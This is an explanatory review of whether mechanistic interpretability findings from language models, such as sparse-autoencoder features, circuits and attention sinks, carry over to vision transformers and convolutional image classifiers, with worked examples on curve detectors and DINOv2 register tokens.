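# Do interpretability findings transfer across vision, science and game-playing networks?

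## What interpretability found in language models, and what transfer would mean

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but training sets the weights, often billions of them, and nobody writes down what each one is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that tries to recover the computation those weights perform. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the subject, counts work as mechanistic interpretability only if the researcher works with the network's internals, not just its inputs and outputs, and intervenes on those internals to support causal claims.

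Most recent interpretability work concerns language models. Its results may or may not also hold for networks that classify photographs, predict protein structures, play chess or forecast the weather, depending partly on how much those networks have in common with language models.

### The transformer

Nearly every current language model is a transformer. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which for text are words or fragments of words. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The network then keeps one running vector per token, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them, so the vector after layer 20 is the original plus everything that layers 1 to 20 added. Researchers can examine these contributions one by one, which is a large part of why they find transformers comparatively easy to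 analyze.

Each layer makes two kinds of update. First, attention heads move information between tokens. Each head computes a query, a key and a value from every token. The better one token's query matches another's key, the more of the second token's value the head copies to the first. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) then process each token separately. One matrix expands the token's vector into a much longer list of numbers, a simple nonlinear function transforms each entry (the original design set negative numbers to zero), and a second matrix maps the result back to the residual stream. Each entry in the longer list is called a neuron.

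This design needs a sequence of vectors and some marking of position, neither of which is specific to words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) fed images to a standard transformer by cutting each one into square patches, flattening each patch's pixels into a list and passing the list through one learned linear map. A 224 by 224 pixel image cut into 16-pixel squares becomes 196 tokens. At the start of training, the position markings don't indicate which patches are neighbours in two dimensions, so the network has to learn that from the images. A protein model can use one token per amino acid, and a chess model one token per square.

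One remaining difference is that a text generator normally lets each token draw only on the tokens before it, while many image and protein transformers let each token draw on the whole input. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) examined two protein models trained to fill in hidden amino acids from the rest of the sequence.

Some of the networks that interpretability researchers study are not transformers. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image, a recurrent network carries a memory from one time step to the next, and a graph network passes information along the edges between points. None of these designs, in its standard form, contains attention heads.

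### Features and superposition

The single neuron is the natural first thing to study, and some neurons have a readable meaning, but others do not. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make connections hard to trace, because when a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible links.

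Olah and colleagues explained this by superposition. In a middle layer of InceptionV1, they found a neuron that detects cars quite cleanly, from wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. This saves neurons, and later layers can still separate cars from dogs because the two seldom appear in the same place. Sharing neurons this way is possible because a space of n dimensions can hold exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, though only n that are exactly perpendicular to one another.

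For this reason, researchers now usually treat a feature as a direction in activation space, which may or may not line up with a neuron. This view is plausible and fairly well supported, but it is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can also form in a network with enough neurons to give every feature its own.

### The working methods

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two approaches. A researcher can start from a concept and search the network for it, or start from the network's parts and try to work out what they do.

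Researchers use probes to look for a concept they have chosen in advance. They collect activations from inputs with and without the concept and train a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, to tell the two groups apart. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the network uses it, because activations correlate with many things that do not affect the output.

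A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no list of concepts in advance. It is a small second network, trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a form called TopK. For an activation vector x it computes

z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

The matrix E gives every dictionary entry a score, and TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The columns of D are the dictionary directions, and b is a learned offset. Training minimises the squared distance between x and the reconstruction x̂. With k = 32, each reconstruction is a weighted sum of 32 directions plus the offset, however large the dictionary. Earlier autoencoders enforced sparsity by penalising the total size of the scores (the L1 penalty), which also shrank the scores of features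 that were clearly present. TopK has no such penalty, and the researcher sets the number of active features directly.

The method works on large models, but the reconstructions lose some information. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's training compute. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 entries active on an average token. One entry responded to both mentions and images of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder had learned only from text.

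It is less clear how much these directions belong to the network and how much to the autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same layer of the language model Llama 3 8B and changed only the random seed. Dictionaries of 131,000 entries shared just 30% of their features. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoder features were no better than neurons for locating the variables a language model uses in a task. A supervised method, which is given the variables to look for, did best.

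Causal evidence comes mostly from activation patching. The researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies a component's activation from the second run into the first, and checks whether the output changes. For example, given "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". If copying an attention head's activation from a run with other names shifts the answer towards one of those names, that head affects which name the model picks. The choice of second input largely determines what the experiment tests. Because both sentences here call for a name, the experiment can test how the model picks one but not how it works out that a name should come next.

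Researchers steer a model by adding a direction to its activations, or removing it, and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Success shows that the direction influences the output, but little more. For example, one direction can make a language model more or less likely to refuse requests, though Barez and colleagues caution that it may not be the only representation of refusal in the model, or a complete one.

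The logit lens applies the network's final output layer directly to activations from the middle, skipping the later layers, to get a provisional answer at each depth. It relies on the middle and final layers using roughly the same coordinates. A shared residual stream encourages this, but we can't assume it in a network built differently.

### Scoring a circuit

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that accounts for one behaviour. To score a circuit, researchers keep it intact, replace everything outside it with activations from the altered input, and measure how much of the performance survives. The usual score is faithfulness:

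F = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

The baseline is the performance after replacing every component. F is 1 when the circuit alone does as well as the full model and 0 when it does no better than the baseline. Suppose a model gives the correct answer an average log probability of −0.2. This drops to −3.0 with every component replaced and to −0.6 with only the circuit intact. Then F = (−0.6 + 3.0) / (−0.2 + 3.0) = 2.4 / 2.8, or about 0.86. Pomerants and colleagues compute faithfulness this way and accept a circuit above 85%, so this one would just pass.

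It would not pass on every scale. Those log probabilities correspond to probabilities of roughly 82%, 5% and 55%, and applying the same formula to the probabilities gives 0.65. Mueller and colleagues use a third quantity, the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong answers, as does *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), a study of vision-language models. Faithfulness percentages from different studies therefore can't be compared without checking what each study measured.

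High faithfulness is also easy to achieve with a large circuit, since the whole network scores 1 by definition. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses a fuller test. It reports each circuit's share of the network's connections. It also runs the reverse experiment, keeping only the connections outside the circuit, which should reduce accuracy to nearly zero. It then compares each circuit with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and all 75 circuits outperformed their random counterparts.

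### Five findings from language models

These methods have produced a number of results about language models, five of which have since been tested in other kinds of network.

- Some attention heads, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats as the standard example of a discovered circuit.
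- Many features are directions in activation space, and only a few of them are active on any one token.
- Some heads put much of their attention on a token with little content, often the first in the text, and such a token is known as an attention sink.
- Adding or removing a single direction can change a whole behaviour, such as whether the model refuses a request.
- Activations can settle a later word, such as the rhyme at the end of a line of verse, before the model has produced the words that lead up to it.

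### The universality claim

Researchers expected findings like these to carry over before the findings were made. In 2020, Olah and colleagues made three claims that they called speculative, and the last was this: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Their evidence, which they described as anecdotal, came only from image networks. Curve detectors, and detectors for the border between coarse and fine patterns, had turned up in four convolutional architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50).

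They also said that better evidence would require researchers to characterise several features closely, show that those same features form in many models, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each. Correlation would not be enough, because a detector for fur and a detector for dog bodies are different features but are active on much the same photographs. If universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of features and look them up in each new model. If it mostly fails, they have to pick a few important models and study each from scratch.

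Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong version of the universality claim. Weak universality means that different networks learn the same algorithms or computational patterns, though they may encode them differently. Recurring attention patterns, features and circuits support this version. Strong universality means that the internal representations themselves converge. It has less support, mainly from numerical measures of similarity that recent studies have found fragile.

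Methods have moved back and forth between vision and language. The circuits approach began with image classifiers and moved to language models, where most of its later development took place. According to *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Makhzani and Frey used sparse autoencoders that keep only the k largest activations to learn image representations in 2013. Language-model researchers later used sparse autoencoders on a much larger scale, and the 2025 paper then applied them to vision transformers.

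*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) connects a vision encoder to a language model so that image tokens can be described using features from the language model's existing labelled dictionary. This avoids having to build and label a separate dictionary for images. The result seems to be weak evidence for universality, because the training procedure pushes the image tokens towards the language features. It therefore does not establish that the vision encoder had those features on its own.

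### Four levels of transfer

"Transfer" can refer to a method, a kind of feature, a circuit, or the geometry in which a network stores its features. One of these can transfer without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

A method transfers if it reveals something in the new network that it would not reveal in an untrained one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A separate language model wrote a description of each sampled feature, and the score measured how well the description picked out the tokens on which the feature was active. In many settings the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, and the gap was narrower in the larger models. Readable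 features alone are therefore poor evidence that a method has transferred. One difference was that features became less tied to single tokens in the later layers of the trained networks, but not in those of the random networks.

Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess, in which SAEs recovered far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They suspect that chess differs from language here because of the data. A word like "serendipitous" is rare and already meaningful in the input, so even a random network preserves something interpretable, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork is not necessarily rare. If that is right, a good result against random networks in one domain is weak evidence about another, and researchers have to repeat the comparison for each new kind of network.

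For a kind of feature to transfer, the new network needs a direction that responds specifically to a comparable property, and changing that direction has to change the output accordingly. Given what Paulo and Belrose found, the feature should also reappear when the autoencoder is trained from another seed. Probes also need an untrained network for comparison. A chess model's input, for example, already contains the position of every piece, so a probe may recover it from activations that only preserve the input.

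Claims about circuits require even more evidence. Researchers must show that a circuit is faithful, small and better than random subsets, and then that its parts do the same jobs in both networks. Equal behaviour is not enough, since two networks can reach the same answer in different ways.

Geometry concerns how the features lie relative to one another, for instance whether they are nearly perpendicular and whether few are active at a time. I think the untrained control matters here at least as much as anywhere else, because Heap and colleagues raise the possibility that text already has this superposed structure and that a random network largely preserves it. A geometric pattern in a trained network could then come from the data rather than from learning.

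### In what respect two circuits are the same

Even with good evidence at each level, it is unclear what it means for two networks to have "the same" circuit. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) proposes five axes along which a claim about one model might hold for another.

| Axis | What the two networks share | Form of the claim |
|---|---|---|
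| Functional | Components that do the same job | Every model tested has heads that do X |
| Positional | The place of those components, absolute or relative | The heads that do X lie about halfway through the layers |
| Developmental | The point in training at which they form | The heads that do X appear after about 2 billion tokens |
| Relational | Their connections to other components | The heads that do X come one layer after the heads that do Y |
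| Configurational | A region or shape in the space of weights or activations | The heads that do X occupy the same region of weight space |

To count as the same, two circuits must at least do the same job. Agreement on the other axes isn't required, but it makes the claim more convincing. Trott considers induction heads good candidates for generalisation because, across language models, they agree in function, development, their link to a second type of head and, roughly, relative position. Another reason to expect them elsewhere is that their job concerns the tokens themselves, rather than a concept humans brought to the analysis, and directly helps with the prediction the network is trained to make. On that reasoning, they are worth looking for wherever sequences repeat and the repeats help prediction.

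Trott tested two of the axes on a simpler case, heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. The test covered four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds of each size, at 16 points in training. The heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or some 2 billion tokens, at every size, though slightly earlier in the larger models. Their position varied much more. Even among the 14-million-parameter models, some seeds formed the heads in layer 3 and others in layer 4. The test measured only where the heads attend, so it does not show whether they serve the same function in each model.

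This was close to the easiest case, with one family of architectures and one set of training data. A position such as "layer 3, head 1" in a language model has no counterpart in a convolutional image classifier. A developmental comparison requires copies of the networks saved during training, which most developers do not release. For networks that differ this much, often only function can be compared, and establishing it requires intervening on both networks.

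## Image classifiers: curve detectors and circuits

InceptionV1 sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. As in any convolutional network, each neuron works like a small detector that slides across the picture. The most closely studied are the curve detectors, a family of ten neurons in an early layer called mixed3b. Each responds to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each also responds most strongly to a different orientation, and its response fades as the curve turns away from that orientation. The network learned these detectors even though training rewarded only correct category labels.

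### Testing the curve detectors

For *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues spent months studying these ten neurons, because researchers disagreed about whether neurons detect properties that people can name. One of the neurons, for example, might have been a clock detector, since many of the photographs that most excited it showed clocks. The team first adjusted images step by step to excite the neuron as much as possible, and always ended up with curves. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. Photographs with curves or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its average output. Some of the remainder was probably labelling error, since many of the other photographs turned out to contain faint curves.

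Photographs contain few clean curves, so the team also drew their own, varying orientation and radius. The most effective drawing raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. The team plotted the whole family together on a radial tuning curve, where the angle is the orientation of the drawn curve and the distance from the centre is the neuron's activation. A neuron selective for orientation appears as a petal on this plot, whereas one that ignored orientation would appear as a circle. The ten petals covered most orientations but left two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The drawings also showed that the detectors are fragile, since barely visible changes to a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

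### Reading the circuit from the weights

Before its nonlinearity, a neuron in mixed3b is a weighted sum of neurons in the previous layer, so researchers can see directly which neurons contribute to it. A curve detector's main inputs are line detectors and simpler curve detectors. A 5 by 5 grid of weights links each earlier detector to each later one, with one weight per relative position.

Olah and colleagues plotted the grids of weights that connect earlier curve detectors to later ones. When the two detectors prefer the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, so the later neuron becomes active when short pieces of curve line up along a longer one. When they prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. The plots are slightly simplified because the researchers multiplied two successive convolutions together and ignored the nonlinearity between them.

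In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found that the weight pattern rotates along with the preferred orientation. They also described an earlier step, in which color changes across a line excite the line detector and changes along the line inhibit it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then set the weights of a small network by hand according to this account. Its neurons responded to drawn curves much as the natural ones did, over a range of radii and orientations. This is unusually strong evidence for the account, because a mistaken one would probably have produced neurons that behaved differently.

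### Filling the gaps

Cammarata and colleagues had attributed the gaps in the radial plot partly to double curve detectors, neurons that respond to two very different orientations and so look polysemantic. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, by then a common tool for language models, to five early layers of the network. Most image positions show background and produce small activations, so Gorton sampled positions with large activations more often.

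Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others filled several of the gaps. One double curve neuron split mainly into three features, two ordinary curve detectors and another double curve detector. As Gorton raised the sparsity penalty, the double feature weakened and the two ordinary ones grew stronger, which suggests that the double feature was an artefact of the autoencoder. Gorton presents these results as examples and does not claim that they show a general pattern.

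*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) raises a more basic problem with counting curve detectors. Orientation is naturally represented as a circle, because it varies continuously and returns to its starting point. The study reports that neurons and autoencoder features both split this circle into pieces. When it used a dictionary whose entries can be small subspaces instead of single directions, one entry stayed active at every orientation and reconstructed the whole circle. If this is right, the number of curve detectors depends partly on the tool used to find them, and two networks could store the same circle but look different when researchers match them direction by direction.

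### Features in vision transformers

The most systematic search for such features in vision transformers is by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*. They studied three models of similar size: a supervised transformer trained on ImageNet labels; CLIP, which learned to match images with captions; and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, choosing settings that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained.

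They first tested whether the features were easier to interpret than neurons. For each layer, they mixed 640 visualisations of features and neurons, hid which was which, and rated each as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable. Sixteen students with no background in the field did the same. Both groups rated features as much more interpretable than neurons at every layer, though scores dipped in the middle layers. The neurons came from the same trained models, so the result is evidence that autoencoder features are easier to interpret than neurons, but it does not replace a comparison with an untrained network, which Heap and colleagues made for language models.

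Kim and colleagues then labelled 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all. Early features mostly concerned colors and lines, and later ones concerned objects and their parts, much as in convolutional networks. Vision researchers usually show the whole images that most activate a feature, but an early feature may be active on only one patch. Showing the top patches instead, as language-model researchers show the top tokens, made many seemingly meaningless early features interpretable.

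Some of the features were curve detectors. Kim and colleagues drew images with a curve in every patch, recorded each feature's strongest response at each angle, and plotted radial tuning curves. Each detector in the second layer responded most strongly to one angle, and together they covered the full circle. This establishes that the detectors are selective for orientation, but the test is narrower than the one the InceptionV1 neurons passed, because taking only the strongest response doesn't show how a detector reacts to changes in curvature.

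They also found position detectors, features that depend on where a patch is and not on what it shows. To find them, they used a measure that Voita and colleagues had applied to language models:

I = (1/T) Σ [ fₚ log(fₚ / f) + (1 − fₚ) log((1 − fₚ) / (1 − f)) ]

Here T is the number of patches, f is how often the feature is active overall, fₚ is how often it is active at patch p, and the sum runs over all patches. A feature that is equally active everywhere scores 0. On a 14 by 14 grid, a feature that is always active in one row and inactive elsewhere scores about 0.26 with natural logarithms. Kim and colleagues counted any feature scoring above 0.05 as a position detector. In early layers these features picked out rows, columns or single patches, and in later layers they covered broader areas. This similarity to language models is not very surprising, because both kinds of transformer receive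 explicit position information with their tokens.

### Why circuits are harder to find in images

Features transferred fairly easily, but circuits did not. Kim and colleagues and Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, describe several ways images are harder to work with than the short texts used in most circuit research.

| | Short texts | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | Often a dozen or so | Hundreds of patches |
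| Altered input | Swap one word | The object covers many patches, and no single one can be swapped |
| Naming features | Usually possible in words | Often easier to show than to describe, such as the gap between two objects |
| Tasks | Ready-made, such as subject-verb agreement | Few clear tasks, and two images of one class may take different routes |
| Gradients | Relatively stable | Noisy, which distorts fast estimates of importance |
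| Output | Scores over a fixed vocabulary | Class scores, or similarity to chosen captions |

The number of tokens mainly affects the amount of computation. A sentence of 15 tokens has 225 ordered pairs of tokens, counting each token with itself, while an image of 196 patches has 38,416. Long documents have the same problem, so it isn't really specific to vision. The lack of tasks seems more fundamental. A language researcher can write a hundred sentences that all require the same grammatical step, but a hundred photographs of teapots may not share any one visual step.

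### The residual replacement model

Kim and colleagues dealt with the large number of tokens by ignoring most interactions between them. Their residual replacement model describes each layer by its autoencoder features, averaged over all patches, plus an error term for what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. It links features in adjacent layers. The researchers do not analyze attention heads and MLPs separately, but the link strengths include the effects of both.

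The importance of a link from feature u to a later feature d is

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u′)

where m is the score of the target class minus the average score of all classes, and u′ is the median activation of u across the dataset. Suppose m rises by 0.5 for each unit of d, d rises by 0.2 for each unit of u, and u is 3 units above its median. The importance is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.3. This approximates activation patching without a separate run for every link.

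The method builds a circuit by starting at the last layer and keeping the k features that matter most for the class. In the layer before, it scores each feature by the total importance of its links to the features already chosen, and again keeps the top k. It repeats this back to the first layer. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit runs from green color, through round shapes and round fruit, to a feature specific to that variety.

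The table gives average faithfulness over 1,500 ImageNet images, in per cent.

| Circuit | Supervised | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Language-model method | 64.9 | 58.9 | 50.7 |
| With selection by links | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
| With corrected gradients as well | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| All changes, but neurons instead of features | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |

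The language-model method ranks a feature by its total effect on everything downstream. Kim and colleagues counted only its effect on features already in the circuit, which helped somewhat. Correcting the gradients helped much more, adding 20 to 30 points. They did this by extending LibraGrad, which prunes and rescales the backward paths through components that make gradients noisy, such as attention and normalisation. Averaging over patches also made the calculation about 200 times faster, so it took a few seconds per image.

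Each of these percentages is an average over circuit sizes, from none of the features to all of them, with scores capped at 100%, rather than the score of a single small circuit. This partly explains why random circuits reach almost 30%, but the gap above random is still large. The reverse test is less informative because removing random circuits already eliminated 78% to 90% of the performance, compared with nearly all of it for the actual circuits.

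Better evidence comes from an intervention. Images in some ImageNet classes often contain misleading cues, such as graffiti on freight cars or eucalyptus around koalas. For seven such classes, Kim and colleagues found the feature for the cue in the circuit of a single image and removed it. The model's score for distinguishing images of the real object from images of the cue alone rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. A method that analyzes each class's whole training set reached 0.917.

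### Edge-by-edge circuits with Vi-CD

Żukowska and colleagues kept closer to the original language-model approach. Their method, Vi-CD, treats attention heads and MLPs as nodes and the contributions between them through the residual stream as edges. It then tests these edges one at a time by activation patching.

Vi-CD requires an altered version of each image that lacks the object but is otherwise similar. The dataset used for this contained images in which software had cut out the object and filled the hole with plausible background. A blank patch would have been simpler, but the model might have reacted to how unusual it looked. Since the background is the same in both versions, edges that carry only background information make no difference, and Vi-CD drops them. A koala circuit would therefore tend to leave out the eucalyptus that Kim and colleagues found, even if the model relies on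 it.

The full graph was too large to search, because every attention head receives its own edges from every earlier component. Żukowska and colleagues merged the heads' inputs into one node per attention layer but kept their outputs separate. This divides the number of edges by roughly the number of heads per layer. Vi-CD then goes through the edges one at a time, replacing the signal on each with the signal from the altered image. It deletes the edge if the score of the correct class barely changes.

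On a supervised vision transformer, the resulting circuits kept nearly perfect accuracy on their class with fewer than 10% of the edges. The best gradient-based method from language research, EAP-IG, needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy, and its simpler predecessor, EAP, did little better than random deletion. The methods ranked in the same order on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. These results fit Kim and colleagues' finding that uncorrected gradients are a large part of the problem. Vi-CD is slower, however, because it has to test every edge at least once.

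Faithfulness here means accuracy on images of the target class, so a circuit that labeled every image "zebra" would score perfectly on zebras. The researchers therefore merged the circuits of two classes and found that the combined circuit could distinguish them without further training.

The circuits are only partly specific to their class. The circuits for two corgi breeds share many more edges with each other than with the revolver circuit, which overlaps most with those for rifles. But when Żukowska and colleagues searched for circuits that distinguish two classes, most of the edges they found belonged to both classes' circuits, which suggests that much of each class circuit does general visual processing.

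The circuits also vary between runs. The team repeated the search 20 times per class with different samples of 128 images, and measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges in either. Typical overlaps were 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.6, two circuits of equal size share three quarters of their edges. Żukowska and colleagues interpret the variation as redundancy in the model, with several routes to the same answer. But they note that small differences in which edges the search selects can compound, and that larger samples gave more consistent circuits. Some of the variation therefore probably comes from the method.

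The circuits do help control the model. Writing a word such as "orange" across a photograph can make CLIP name the word instead of the object. Żukowska and colleagues found circuits for 13 such words and removed the direction associated with the text from the components that feed the circuits' edges. For large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. For text around the border, the defence reduced clean accuracy more, by about 7 percentage points. Steering the same number of randomly chosen edges worked much less well.

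### Same response or same mechanism

Curve detectors can be compared directly across architectures. Kim and colleagues traced the inputs to one in the supervised transformer. Color-contrast features combine into a line detector, line detectors combine into a curve detector, and curve and line detectors combine into a detector for the upper half of a curve. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in the same order. In CLIP and DINOv2, lines at different angles also combine into curves. In Trott's terms, the detectors match in function and in their relations to other components, and they appear early in both kinds of network.

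This goes beyond a similar response, but it does not meet Olah and colleagues' test for universality, which was the same weight pattern between the same features. The InceptionV1 circuit was recognisable as a method for detecting curves because of its spatial layout, in which short pieces of curve excited the detector at the right points and opposite ones inhibited it. Kim and colleagues averaged over patches, which discards that layout, so their circuit shows which features contribute to a curve detector but not how their positions matter. The evidence is also limited to one worked example per model.

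The details probably differ in transformers, because InceptionV1 slides its detectors across the image, whereas the earliest transformer features depend on the patch grid. Kim and colleagues describe a corner detector that responds to a corner inside one patch but not to the same corner split across several. The curves the two networks detect may also differ in scale. Over a 16-pixel patch, an arc with a radius of 60 pixels departs from a straight line by only about half a pixel, so a curve that bends visibly within one patch must be much tighter than those the InceptionV1 detectors prefer. A transformer can detect such a curve inside a single token, without combining evidence from neighbouring positions.

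Current evidence best supports the claim that both architectures have orientation-selective curve features and build them from lines. To show that both use the same mechanism, researchers would have to patch line features at individual positions in the transformer and check whether the curve detector responds only when those features lie along a curve.

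## DINOv2: register tokens and the geometry of features

DINOv2 is an image transformer trained on photographs without labels. It is one of the models in which Kim and colleagues found curve detectors. During training, a student network learns to match a teacher network's output on the same photograph and to predict the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student. In both tasks, the output is a set of probabilities over 128,000 learned prototypes. Researchers usually freeze the trained network and train a small linear model on top of it, for instance to name the object, outline it or estimate distances.

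DINOv2 has one token per patch, plus a class token that summarises the whole image. Newer versions also have register tokens, which researchers added because a few patches were attracting far too much attention. Language models show a similar pattern, called the attention sink.

### Why a head needs somewhere to put its attention

An attention head converts its match scores into weights with a function called softmax. If sᵢⱼ is the score between token i's query and token j's key, and vⱼ is token j's value, then the weight and the head's output are

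Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

The attention weights are all positive and add up to 1, so a head has to mix in something even if no token is relevant. It can still add almost nothing to the residual stream by giving a high score to a token whose value is close to zero. With 16 tokens, a score of 5 for that token and 0 for the rest gives it about 91% of the attention.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, proved that a head which concentrates on one token and outputs almost nothing must find a small value there:

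‖v_sink‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

Here ε is the largest share of attention that goes to tokens other than the sink, δ is the maximum length of the output, and V is the length of the longest value. If 95% of the attention goes to the sink, the output is no longer than 0.01 and no value is longer than 1, the sink's value has length at most 0.06 / 0.95, or about 0.063.

### Sinks and massive activations in language models

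The term "attention sink" comes from Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, who wanted language models to process very long texts while keeping only recent tokens in memory. With the latest 1,024 tokens of a book in memory, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 (perplexity measures prediction error, and lower is better). Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 instead lowered it to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their content. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the fact that every later token can attend to the first ones, which makes them easy to train as sinks.

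These tokens have a few extremely large activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that, on a short text, at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations in a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B were massive, and the largest was about 10,000 times the median. They always appeared in the same two dimensions of the vector, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. They emerged in layer 2, and from layer 3 onwards most attention went to those tokens.

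This probably works because the network rescales each token's vector before attention. A few huge entries then dominate the vector, making it nearly the same whatever the word was, so the model can learn to make other tokens' queries match its key. Two interventions support this explanation. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four activations to zero, average accuracy on a set of question-answering tasks fell from 69% to 37%. When they instead set each activation to its average over many texts, accuracy did not change. The model therefore depends on these activations, even though they carry no information about the particular text.

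Softmax does seem to be part of the cause. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) replaced it with sigmoid attention, whose weights need not add up to 1, and no sinks formed in models of up to a billion parameters. The massive activations are less essential to the sinks. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that the two occur together largely because current designs rescale the vectors before each layer's computation, and that they can occur separately without this step.

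### The same pattern in background patches

In image transformers, the first clue was that LOST, a method that finds objects by grouping patches with similar features, worked well on the original DINO but poorly on DINOv2. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced this to a small group of patch tokens with very long vectors. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch vectors had a length below 100, but 2.4% exceeded 150. These outliers appeared around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They mostly lay in uniform background, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

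Darcet and colleagues then used probes to find out what the outliers contained. The table gives accuracy in per cent for single tokens.

| Probe | Normal patch | Outlier patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the image | 41.7 | 22.8 | – |
| ImageNet category | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |

The outlier tokens had lost much of the information about their own patches but contained a lot about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network finds redundant patches and reuses their tokens to store global information.

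They added a few learnable tokens, called registers, to the input to give the model dedicated storage. They retrained the model with these tokens and discarded them at the output, and the outlier patches disappeared. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts, though they used four. With DINOv2, LOST's score on a standard set of photographs rose from 35.3 to 55.4, and classification accuracy rose slightly. With OpenCLIP the outliers also disappeared, but LOST's score fell from 38.8 to 37.1, so removing outliers does not always improve the score.

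*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) achieved a similar effect to adding registers without retraining the model. It identified the neurons that create the outliers and edited their activations.

### Is the cause the same?

Darcet and colleagues describe outlier patches as a workspace for information about the image. Sun, Chen and colleagues dispute this. They found that in image transformers too, massive activations act as fixed biases, and that registers learn values that do not depend on the image.

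Fesser and colleagues found that both kinds of account are correct for some sinks. Some sinks allow a head to do nothing, as in the softmax explanation. Others have a value vector of ordinary length, which the head copies to many tokens at once. They call this broadcasting. The two kinds of sink look identical in an attention map. In the giant DINOv2 model, do-nothing sinks, whose value vectors were less than a fifth of the usual length, were concentrated in the early and middle layers, while broadcasting sinks were concentrated in the deeper layers.

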